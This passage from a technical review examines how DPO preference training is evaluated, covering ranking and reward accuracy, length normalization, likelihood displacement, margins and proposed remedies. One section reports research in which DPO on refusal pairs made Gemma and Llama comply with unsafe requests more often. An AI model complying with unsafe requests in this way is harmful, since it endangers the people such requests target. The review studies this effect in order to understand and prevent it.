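In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that well-known models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. They tested ten pretrained or supervised fine-tuned models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, and four models after preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tülu 2 DPO 7B, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. They drew 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. The clear exception to the 60% ceiling was the synthetic dataset Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, where most models exceeded 90% on one version of the measure. Scores on two other datasets are not comparable with the rest, because an example counted as correct only if the model put all the responses to a prompt in the right order. One of these, UltraFeedback, has four responses per prompt, so guessing would succeed 1 time in 24, or about 4%, and the models scored between 1% and 4%.

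Two of the DPO models can be compared with their own SFT versions, which isolates preference training from the rest of post-training. DPO barely changed how these models rank other people's preference pairs. On HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot replies, the Tülu model's score went from 51.8% to 51.4% and Zephyr's from 49.5% to 50.9%. On two further pairwise datasets, DPO changed neither model's score by more than 1.4 points, and the changes had no consistent direction.

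Those percentages use length-normalized likelihoods, which correct for the low raw likelihoods of long responses by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If a 50-token response has an average log-likelihood of −1 nat per token and a 200-token response averages −0.8, their raw log-likelihoods are −50 and −160. The short response ranks first on raw log-likelihood, but dividing by length puts the long one first.

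Normalizing for length changes the scores substantially. On the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, all fourteen models had raw ranking accuracies between 23.1% and 24.8%. GPT-2 and Gemma 7B differ so much in ability that their scores would probably not be this close if they reflected judgments of quality. The likely explanation is that the shorter response nearly always has the higher raw likelihood, and raters chose it in only about a quarter of the pairs. With normalization, the accuracies ranged more widely, from 41% to 45%.

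Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample responses in proportion to their normalized likelihoods, so a normalized ranking may be a poor guide to what the model will write. Normalization may also overcorrect for length, because later tokens in a long response are often easier to predict than earlier ones.

### What perfect training would achieve

Even perfect training would not rank every pair correctly, because the KL penalty ties the model to its reference. For the exact solution of the RLHF objective, from which DPO is derived, the log ratio is

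$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in rewards is $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Substituting this gives the ideal log ratio:

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response and beta is 0.1, perfect training adds ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 nats, to the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. If the rejected response starts 20 nats ahead, it is still 6.1 nats ahead after training, so the model remains about 460 times more likely to write it than the chosen one. The model has still learned this pair perfectly by the standard of the training objective, because the reward margin is 0.1 × 13.9, or 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a preference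 probability of 80%, the same as the raters'.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the same situation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and show that the ideal model keeps the wrong order whenever the reference model's error is at least as large as the difference in true rewards divided by beta. They conclude that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives, with DPO seeking only an advantage over the reference model. That conclusion seems too strong, because the derivation above holds for either sign of $\delta^*$, and both methods have the same optimum when the data contain the true shares of raters. Yang and colleagues also note that RLHF leaves such pairs in the wrong order too. The problem therefore comes from the penalty both methods share for moving away from the reference model, and switching from DPO to RLHF would not remove it.

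To find out how close real models come to this ideal, Chen and colleagues needed to know how many raters preferred each response. They used the validation split of Alpaca Farm, which has four human votes per pair. Since they did not know every model's beta, they tried values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result as the ideal:

| Model | Normalized accuracy | Ideal | Raw accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
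| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps range from 19 points for Gemma with normalization to 59 points for Llama without it, but the ideal figures are unreliable. Where all four raters agreed, the calculation uses a true share of about 99.9%, which would add 69 nats at a beta of 0.1. A true share of 85% could easily produce the same four votes and would add only 17 nats.

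Some of the raw figures are also hard to believe. The lowest ideal value for Zephyr is 90%, although its SFT version ranked only about 42% of the pairs correctly. At a beta of 10, perfect training would move even a unanimous pair by just 0.7 nats, so reaching 90% would require nearly half of all pairs to start within 0.7 nats of a tie. That is implausible for whole responses of different lengths. At a beta of 0.01, perfect training adds 100 nats or more to every pair in this dataset, so an ideal near 100% is more credible, and the real models fall far short of it.

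### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 sampled training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew. But when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly were ones that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

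A short theorem in the same paper explains why a falling loss says so little. Since the loss on a pair depends only on the reward margin, one can calculate how low it must be for the ranking to be correct:

$$\text{loss} \le \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta\,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. With beta at 0.1, if the rejected response starts with a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls to 0.13. If the gap is 50 nats, the loss must fall to 0.007. If the chosen response starts 10 nats higher, the pair stays correctly ranked even if its loss rises to 1.3. Two models with the same average loss can therefore have very different ranking accuracies. In HH-RLHF, the hardest pairs to reverse had much longer responses than the easy ones, and the easy pairs tended to have clearer labels.

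Training also slows down before it reaches the required loss. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{reward margin})$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. In an example from Yuan and colleagues with a beta of 1, the chosen response starts 3 nats behind the rejected one, and training narrows the gap to 1 nat. By then $\sigma(-\text{reward margin})$ has dropped to 0.12, although the model still ranks the rejected response higher. They call this premature satisfaction.

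Their remedy, HyPO, changes the loss only for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, by treating $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as zero. They compared it with DPO on Llama-3-8B, using the same SFT checkpoint, UltraFeedback data and settings for both. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO, or a d' of 0.21 and 0.37. Another language model, acting as the judge, preferred the HyPO model's responses to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. This newer model thus still ranks poorly after ordinary DPO, partly because of the reference term in the loss. A better reference model helps only somewhat. Even one already aligned with SimPO, which trains on likelihoods without a reference model, ranked about 45% of the training pairs wrongly.

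Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better responses. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rates on 500 prompts during the DPO training of Pythia 2.8B. The two began to move in opposite directions while the loss on test data was still falling, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the divergence. They also varied the weight of the reference term in the loss from 0 to 2, where 1 is ordinary DPO. At weights of 1.25 and above, which hold the model closer to the reference, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together. They suggest that increasing the margins between chosen and rejected responses too far damages the writing ability acquired in pretraining. Ranking accuracy cannot detect such damage because it is measured only on texts supplied to the model.

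### What a ranking score estimates

A ranking accuracy is easily taken for a property of the model alone. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines what it estimates more carefully:

$$A_M(P) = \Pr_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim P}\big[S_M(x,y_c) > S_M(x,y_r)\big]$$

$A_M(P)$ is the probability that model $M$ gives the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one on a pair drawn at random from the population $P$. The score $S_M$ can be a raw likelihood, a normalized likelihood or something else. A benchmark provides a sample from $P$, so its result estimates $A_M(P)$ for one scoring rule and one population of pairs. Chen and colleagues found that, with the same normalized score, the pretrained Llama 2 7B correctly ranked 94% of the synthetic pairs but 52% of the HH-RLHF test pairs.

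Li also calculates how many pairs are enough. To be at least 95% sure that the estimate lies within $\epsilon$ of the true value, it suffices to have

$$K \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.05}$$

independent pairs. That is 738 pairs for an error of 5 points and 4,612 for an error of 2 points. The bound is cautious, and it covers only chance in the choice of pairs. Wrong labels, or pairs that don't represent the preferences of interest, can bias the estimate however large the sample is.

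The same paper has results for newer models. Li scored 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with the normalized likelihoods of Qwen2.5 models before and after post-training:

| Parameters | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

These scores are well above the 2024 ones, but both the models and the pairs differ, so the increase doesn't show that newer models rank better. Comparisons within each row are more informative. Post-training as a whole raised the largest model's d' from about 0.85 to 1.05, while the gains for the two smallest models were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the ranking ability was already there after pretraining. Accuracy was highest on pairs about code and lower on safety, refusals and deliberately tricky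 pairs.

### What likelihood contains besides quality

Likelihood was never meant to measure quality, which is the strongest reason for caution with all these figures. Li lists frequency, typical style, length, formatting and tokenization among the things that affect it. Common wording alone can decide a ranking, as with "heart attack" and its rarer synonyms, so a model may rank a pair wrongly and still answer correctly when asked which response is better.

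The near-identical raw scores on the Reddit data support this objection, at least for length. The objection also applies to high scores. Post-training makes a model more likely to write in the style of an assistant, and if the chosen responses in RewardBench have more of that style, this alone would raise the Qwen models' scores. A ranking accuracy near 50% therefore isn't good evidence that a model cannot tell the responses apart, nor is a rise of a few points good evidence that it has learned to. A direct test would compare each checkpoint's likelihoods with its stated judgments of the same pairs.

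The objection applies less to reward accuracy. Subtracting a response's reference log-likelihood largely cancels whatever made it likely under the reference model, such as brevity or common wording. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), three DPO-trained models reached reward accuracies between 75% and 82% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. This is far above the 56% ranking accuracy that Yuan and colleagues found with UltraFeedback, though the models and the exact pairs differ. DPO had clearly taught these models something that separates chosen from rejected responses. That could still be a difference in length or wording that the models learned during training, since subtracting the reference log-likelihood removes only what was there before training.

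### How implicit rewards generalize

Comparing the implicit reward with a separate reward model on unfamiliar data can show what the implicit reward has learned. Lin and colleagues trained both from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the separate model was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst.

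The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate than the separate reward model. After training on Chatbot Arena conversations, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate on two of the other datasets and averaged higher on RewardBench, 60% against 56%. Where the implicit reward is less accurate, this can affect later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses from Gemma 2B for two more rounds of DPO. The final length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

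The difference is puzzling, since both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. It used a task in which checking a response is much easier than producing one. Given a description of a network, a correct response lists its points in an order that forms a closed route through all of them, known as a Hamiltonian cycle. A trained Pythia-1B model's implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the separate reward model's 98.0%, but the model could not write a single correct route. A model can therefore rank responses almost perfectly without being able to produce the correct ones.

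Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward's greater dependence on the specific words in the training responses. A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole response. These internal numbers tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward is instead a sum of terms for individual tokens, and the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must add up to one. If training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of a response, it takes probability from alternatives such as "Certainly", even though they mean the same. For one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, they prove that the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from the training responses, however long training lasts.

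The effect was large in a small experiment with longer responses, in which Razin and colleagues trained four models on statements that the chosen responses agreed with and the rejected ones disagreed with. The separate reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked all the original responses correctly. When the responses were paraphrased, the reward models still made no errors, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to a d' of −2.9, which means the implicit rewards still separated agreement from disagreement almost completely but ranked them in the wrong order. Training had raised the likelihood of the chosen responses' exact wording and lowered the likelihood of other ways to say the same thing.

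With realistic data, the results were less extreme and more mixed. These are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75% | 65% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 67% | 60% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
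| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97% | 97% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 99% | 52% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The fifth row is the clearest real case of learned wording. The implicit reward was nearly perfect on held-out pairs from its own mathematics dataset but close to chance on another mathematics dataset. The third row shows the opposite pattern, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. On familiar data, they found the implicit reward 10 points behind on UltraFeedback, whereas Lin and colleagues found it level. How far it falls behind evidently depends on the data and the training set-up.

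Held-out pairs from the training dataset are a weak test of discrimination because they share much of their wording with the training pairs. An evaluator can make the test stricter by having another model paraphrase both responses in each pair and then recomputing the reward accuracy. Paraphrasing leaves differences in length largely intact, so the evaluator should also report the accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

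## What margins show and what they hide

Reward accuracy uses only the sign of each reward margin. Developers also watch the average size of the margins during DPO training, because it usually grows steadily and seems to measure how well the model has learned the preferences. But the average can grow while both responses become less likely, or without the model getting any better at separating preferred from rejected responses.

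### Difference and mean

For one pair, $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are again the changes in the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. Their difference and mean are

$$D = \Delta_c - \Delta_r, \qquad M = \frac{\Delta_c + \Delta_r}{2}$$

These two numbers contain the same information as the original ones, since $\Delta_c = M + D/2$ and $\Delta_r = M - D/2$. In the DPO loss, M cancels:

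$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) = -\log \sigma(\beta D)$$

Suppose that two training runs start from the same model and change the log-likelihoods of one pair as follows, with beta at 0.1:

| | Before training | Joint fall | Opposite changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −55 | −31 |
| Rejected response | −42 | −75 | −51 |
| Difference D | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Mean M | 0 | −24 | 0 |
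| Loss | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When both responses become less likely, the chosen response ends up about 3 million times less likely than before, while it ends up about 8,000 times more likely when the two move in opposite directions. Both runs have the same loss and reward margin. They also have the same final ranking, because the chosen response ends up 20 nats ahead in each.

Training can lower both likelihoods this unevenly. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports average log-likelihoods for GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones, so D grew by about 117 nats while M fell by about 120. A thousand passes is far more than usual, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen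 by 33 nats after 100.

M can be negative even when the implicit reward of the chosen responses barely changes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes DPO training with an added term that rewards the model for keeping chosen responses likely. The implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. M, the mean of the two rewards, is therefore about −7, almost entirely because of the rejected responses.

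### How far this resembles sensitivity and criterion

The formulas have the same form because d' is the difference between z(H) and z(F), and c is their mean with its sign reversed. A general readiness to refuse does not change d', just as D does not change if both responses in a pair lose 24 nats.

D is measured in nats for one pair, whereas d' compares two classes of cases in units of their spread. More importantly, a model either refuses a request or answers it, so a shift in the criterion toward refusal can only turn answers into refusals. Likelihoods, by contrast, sum to one over all possible responses, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely, and M does not show which.

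When preference training makes both responses in a pair less likely, the total probability they lose is tiny. A response with a log-likelihood of −40 has a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸, so losing all of it would, by itself, barely change the probabilities of other responses. The drop matters because the same parameters also determine the likelihoods of many similar responses, which may fall too.

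The DPO loss does not directly limit where this probability goes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that many models minimize the loss. Given one such model, we can get another by multiplying the likelihoods of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor and distributing the remaining probability over other responses in any way.

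### Likelihood displacement

By 2024 several groups had noticed that DPO often makes chosen responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as the chosen responses having a lower average log-likelihood after training than before, even though the loss has fallen. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

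Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average of the largest falls during training for some of the pairs:

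| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

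The largest fall, in the first row, is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected answers have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

The last step of the model's computation explains how this can happen. The model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, known as a hidden embedding, and has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and the scores determine the probabilities. To increase the chosen token's lead, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, where $W_c$ and $W_r$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. If the token vectors stay fixed, every token's score then changes in proportion to

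$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each word's vector is a single number for how strongly the word expresses agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it by −2 − (−3) = +1, toward agreement, so each word's score changes by that word's number. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" were 10%, 85% and 5%, they become about 86%, 13% and 0.3%. The log-probability of "No" relative to "Never" has risen by 1 nat, which lowers the loss, but the model now answers "Yes".

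For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

$S_c$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and $S_r$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score predicts that the chosen response's likelihood will fall. To test this, the pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by score, and a model was trained on each of five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls. Rejected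 responses that are longer than the chosen ones tend to raise the score, so the later experiments used a version that corrects for length.

In those experiments, Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, refusals increased.

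This is strong evidence that a preference loss can fall while the model's behaviour moves in the wrong direction. But all the prompts were unsafe, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate or tell whether discrimination got worse. Llama's z-transformed hit rate, z(H), fell by about 1.1. If refusals of harmless requests fell by the same amount on the z scale, only the criterion moved. If they did not fall at all, d' dropped by about 1.1.

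### When a fall is to be expected

Some fall in M is unavoidable. Suppose that both responses in each pair are samples from the reference model and that training did not use these pairs. Averaged over them, M is

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

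This is a KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, and it can't be negative. Any training that changes the probabilities of the reference model's own responses therefore makes them less likely on average, whether it makes the model better or worse. Chosen responses become more likely on average only if the average D is more than twice this divergence.

Training can improve a model even when it makes the chosen response less likely. Suppose the reference model writes good responses 50% of the time, mediocre ones 30% and poor ones 20%, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0. With beta at 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective changes these shares to about 91%, 7% and 2%. If a pair has a mediocre chosen response and a poor rejected one, both become less likely. The chosen response is better than the rejected one, but it can still be worse than what the model would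 usually write.

DPO reliably finds this solution only if the data also contain good responses, since the loss does not determine what happens to responses outside the data. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general chat training, because DPO has improved many chat models. Displacement is more concerning in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

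### Where the probability goes

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) later tried to follow the lost probability in *Rethinking DPO*. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair. This declined steadily under DPO, so probability was moving to responses outside the pairs, but the measurement does not identify which ones.

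Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, argue that when the chosen response loses probability, most of it goes to whichever response was already the most likely. They tested their theory on the question "11 × 12 = ?" with 500 responses sampled from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used five correct responses as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, and the model's most likely response was in neither group. Training made the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the most likely response also gained probability. The experiment covers only one question, and it doesn't test what happens when chosen responses lose probability, because here they gained it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern, called squeezing, in which both responses in a pair become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs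 the model is already confident in.

In Razin and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, a token gains more probability the better its vector matches the direction of training. The two accounts are compatible because the match determines the factor by which a token's probability grows, and a given factor adds more probability to a token that was already likely.

Interference between examples can also make chosen responses less likely. Kim and colleagues found that a single training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and hardly affected unrelated responses, though a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. After a step on a whole batch, many of the chosen responses had become less likely. They attribute this partly to updates for one response affecting others with similar meanings.

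### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT objective for the chosen response to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop, although filtering the data raised refusals further. Cho and colleagues point out that the added term can outweigh the DPO term. With beta at 0.1 and the usual weight of 1, it pushes up the probability of the chosen response at least ten times as strongly, and the ratio grows during training. In their Qwen run, it drove the probability of the chosen responses toward 100% and moved the model far from its reference.

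Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much training can lower the loss by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces that response's likelihood in the loss with a weighted average of its likelihoods under the trained and reference models. For a single pair of responses, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least half its original likelihood if the weights are equal and the loss falls at every step. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO, from one run each.

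Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the form of the KL penalty. They show that the DPO loss also fits a version of the RLHF problem that penalizes movement only on responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, its solution cuts the likelihood of every response in the data to at most 37% of its original value. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest when a likelihood is unchanged. In their experiments, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

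Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, make the trade-off explicit. They multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. Written in terms of difference and mean, the quantity inside the loss becomes

$$\beta(\Delta_c - f\Delta_r) = \beta\left[\frac{1+f}{2}\,D + (1-f)\,M\right]$$

At $f = 1$ this is the DPO loss, and M drops out. At any lower $f$, a fall in M increases the loss. At $f = 0.5$, the loss is 0.62 for the joint fall in the earlier example and 0.23 for the opposite changes, whereas DPO gives 0.15 for both.

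The drawback is a smaller margin. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, lower values of $f$ left the chosen responses in the test set more likely but lowered reward accuracy. At $f = 0.95$, accuracy hardly changed, while the perplexity of the chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so the difference is 1.4 nats per token. The lower perplexity confirms that the method does what its formula implies, but it isn't independent evidence of better responses.

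Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rated the models' answers from 1 to 10, are mixed. Llama scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f$ at 0.9, 6.44 at 0.95 and 6.12 at 0.5. For Qwen 2 7B, none of the ten fixed values of $f$ beat DPO's 6.88, though raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so most of these differences could be chance. The clearest result is that protecting the chosen responses too strongly loses much of what preference training gained.

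### Why a larger margin is not better discrimination

Knowing M as well as D still leaves the question of how large a difference has to be. Suppose that every log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is multiplied by 3. Rescaling the likelihoods so that they sum to one again adds the same constant to both responses to a prompt, and this cancels in D. Every D is then three times as large, and so is the average margin. But no D has changed sign, so reward accuracy is the same. The spread of D has also tripled, which leaves the standardized margin unchanged:

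$$\text{standardized margin} = \frac{\text{mean of } D}{\text{standard deviation of } D}$$

If D is normally distributed across pairs, reward accuracy is $\Phi$ of the standardized margin. The invented example in the previous section, with a mean of 10 nats and a standard deviation of 10, had an accuracy of 84%. A mean of 30 with a standard deviation of 50 would triple the average margin but lower the accuracy to 73%. When D is far from normal, for example because a few pairs have enormous margins, accuracy will not match $\Phi$ of the standardized margin, which is a reason to report both.

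The scale still affects behaviour, since tripling all of a model's log-ratios moves it much further from its reference. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that this scale can change with almost no change in the loss. Beta has two roles in DPO. As the preference scale, it converts D into the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response, $\sigma(\beta D)$. As the optimization scale, it multiplies the size of each training step. Halving beta and doubling the learning rate can therefore keep $\beta D$ and the loss almost the same throughout training while making D twice as large.

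Kruzhilov compared two training runs of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. One used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used a beta of 0.02 and half that learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3 and their length-adjusted win rates by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov proposes subtracting the starting value of 0.69 from the loss and dividing by beta, which leaves the optimum unchanged but makes the losses of such runs visibly different.

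If raters' errors are normally distributed, the probability that they prefer the chosen response is $\Phi(\beta D)$. This is the forced-choice formula from signal detection theory, with $\beta D$ in place of $d'/\sqrt{2}$. It gives the model's prediction of how reliably raters would choose correctly on this pair. A confident prediction can be wrong, so assessing the model's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with raters' actual choices across many pairs.

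Choosing a model by its margin can therefore mean choosing one that reasons poorly. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three families of 7-billion-parameter models with many values of beta. For Llama 2 7B, the margin and performance on logic tasks had a correlation of −0.91, so the beta values that produced the largest margins tended to produce the worst reasoning.

### When accuracy and rated quality diverge

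Neither accuracy nor the standardized margin shows whether margins are larger for pairs whose responses differ more in quality. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored every response. They measured how closely each model's margins correlated with the difference between the two responses' scores. Like accuracy, this correlation does not change when all margins grow by the same factor.

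Their method compares pairs with each other and trains the model so that the pair with the stronger preference has the larger margin. They chose which pairs to compare in two ways. Iterative sampling compares each preference with the same number of weaker ones, while random sampling draws two pairs at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger of the two.

| | Reward accuracy | Correlation with score difference | Rank correlation | Win rate against DPO |
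|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 0.30 | – |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 57.8% |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling did better on accuracy alone, raising d' from 0.79 to 1.19, while random sampling left it unchanged. But random sampling produced the margins that best matched rated quality, and a larger reward model preferred its responses more often. Iterative sampling gained its extra accuracy on pairs with nearly equal scores and became less accurate on pairs with a clear winner. Accuracy counts every pair equally, even though an error on a close pair matters little and the pair's label may well be wrong.

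Chittepu and colleagues also replaced the labels marking which preference was stronger with random ones. The iterative version's accuracy rose slightly, but its win rate and correlations got worse. Its gain in accuracy therefore probably came from how often training used each pair, not from information about the strength of preferences. On RewardBench, the iterative version was 12 points more accurate than DPO on chat but 6 points less accurate on reasoning, so the gain did not carry over evenly to other data.

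### What to report together

An evaluator can compute all of the following on held-out pairs at each checkpoint, using the same pairs every time:

| Quantity | Calculation | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs with D above zero | How often the implicit reward favours the chosen response |
| Standardized margin | Mean of D divided by its standard deviation | Separation, regardless of beta and of how far all margins have grown |
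| Change for chosen responses | Average $\Delta_c$ | Likelihood displacement, if negative |
| Change for rejected responses | Average $\Delta_r$ | Whether the margin comes mostly from suppressing these responses |
| Change for new samples from the reference model | Average log-ratio over these samples | The fall to expect for the model's usual responses |
| Change for new samples from the trained model | Average log-ratio over these samples | The KL divergence that RLHF penalizes |

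The reference samples provide a baseline for the chosen responses. If chosen responses lose 15 nats of log-probability while new samples from the reference model lose 40, training has made the chosen responses more likely relative to that model's usual output. If the new samples lose only 5, the chosen responses have become relatively less likely. The comparison is fairest when the responses have similar lengths, because a log-ratio adds up changes over all tokens.

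Someone also has to read the samples from the trained model, because their average log-ratio measures only how far the model has moved. In the refusal experiment, the log-likelihoods showed that the preferred refusals were becoming less likely, but only newly generated responses showed that the model was complying with unsafe requests rather than wording its refusals differently.

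## Win rates and changes in length and style

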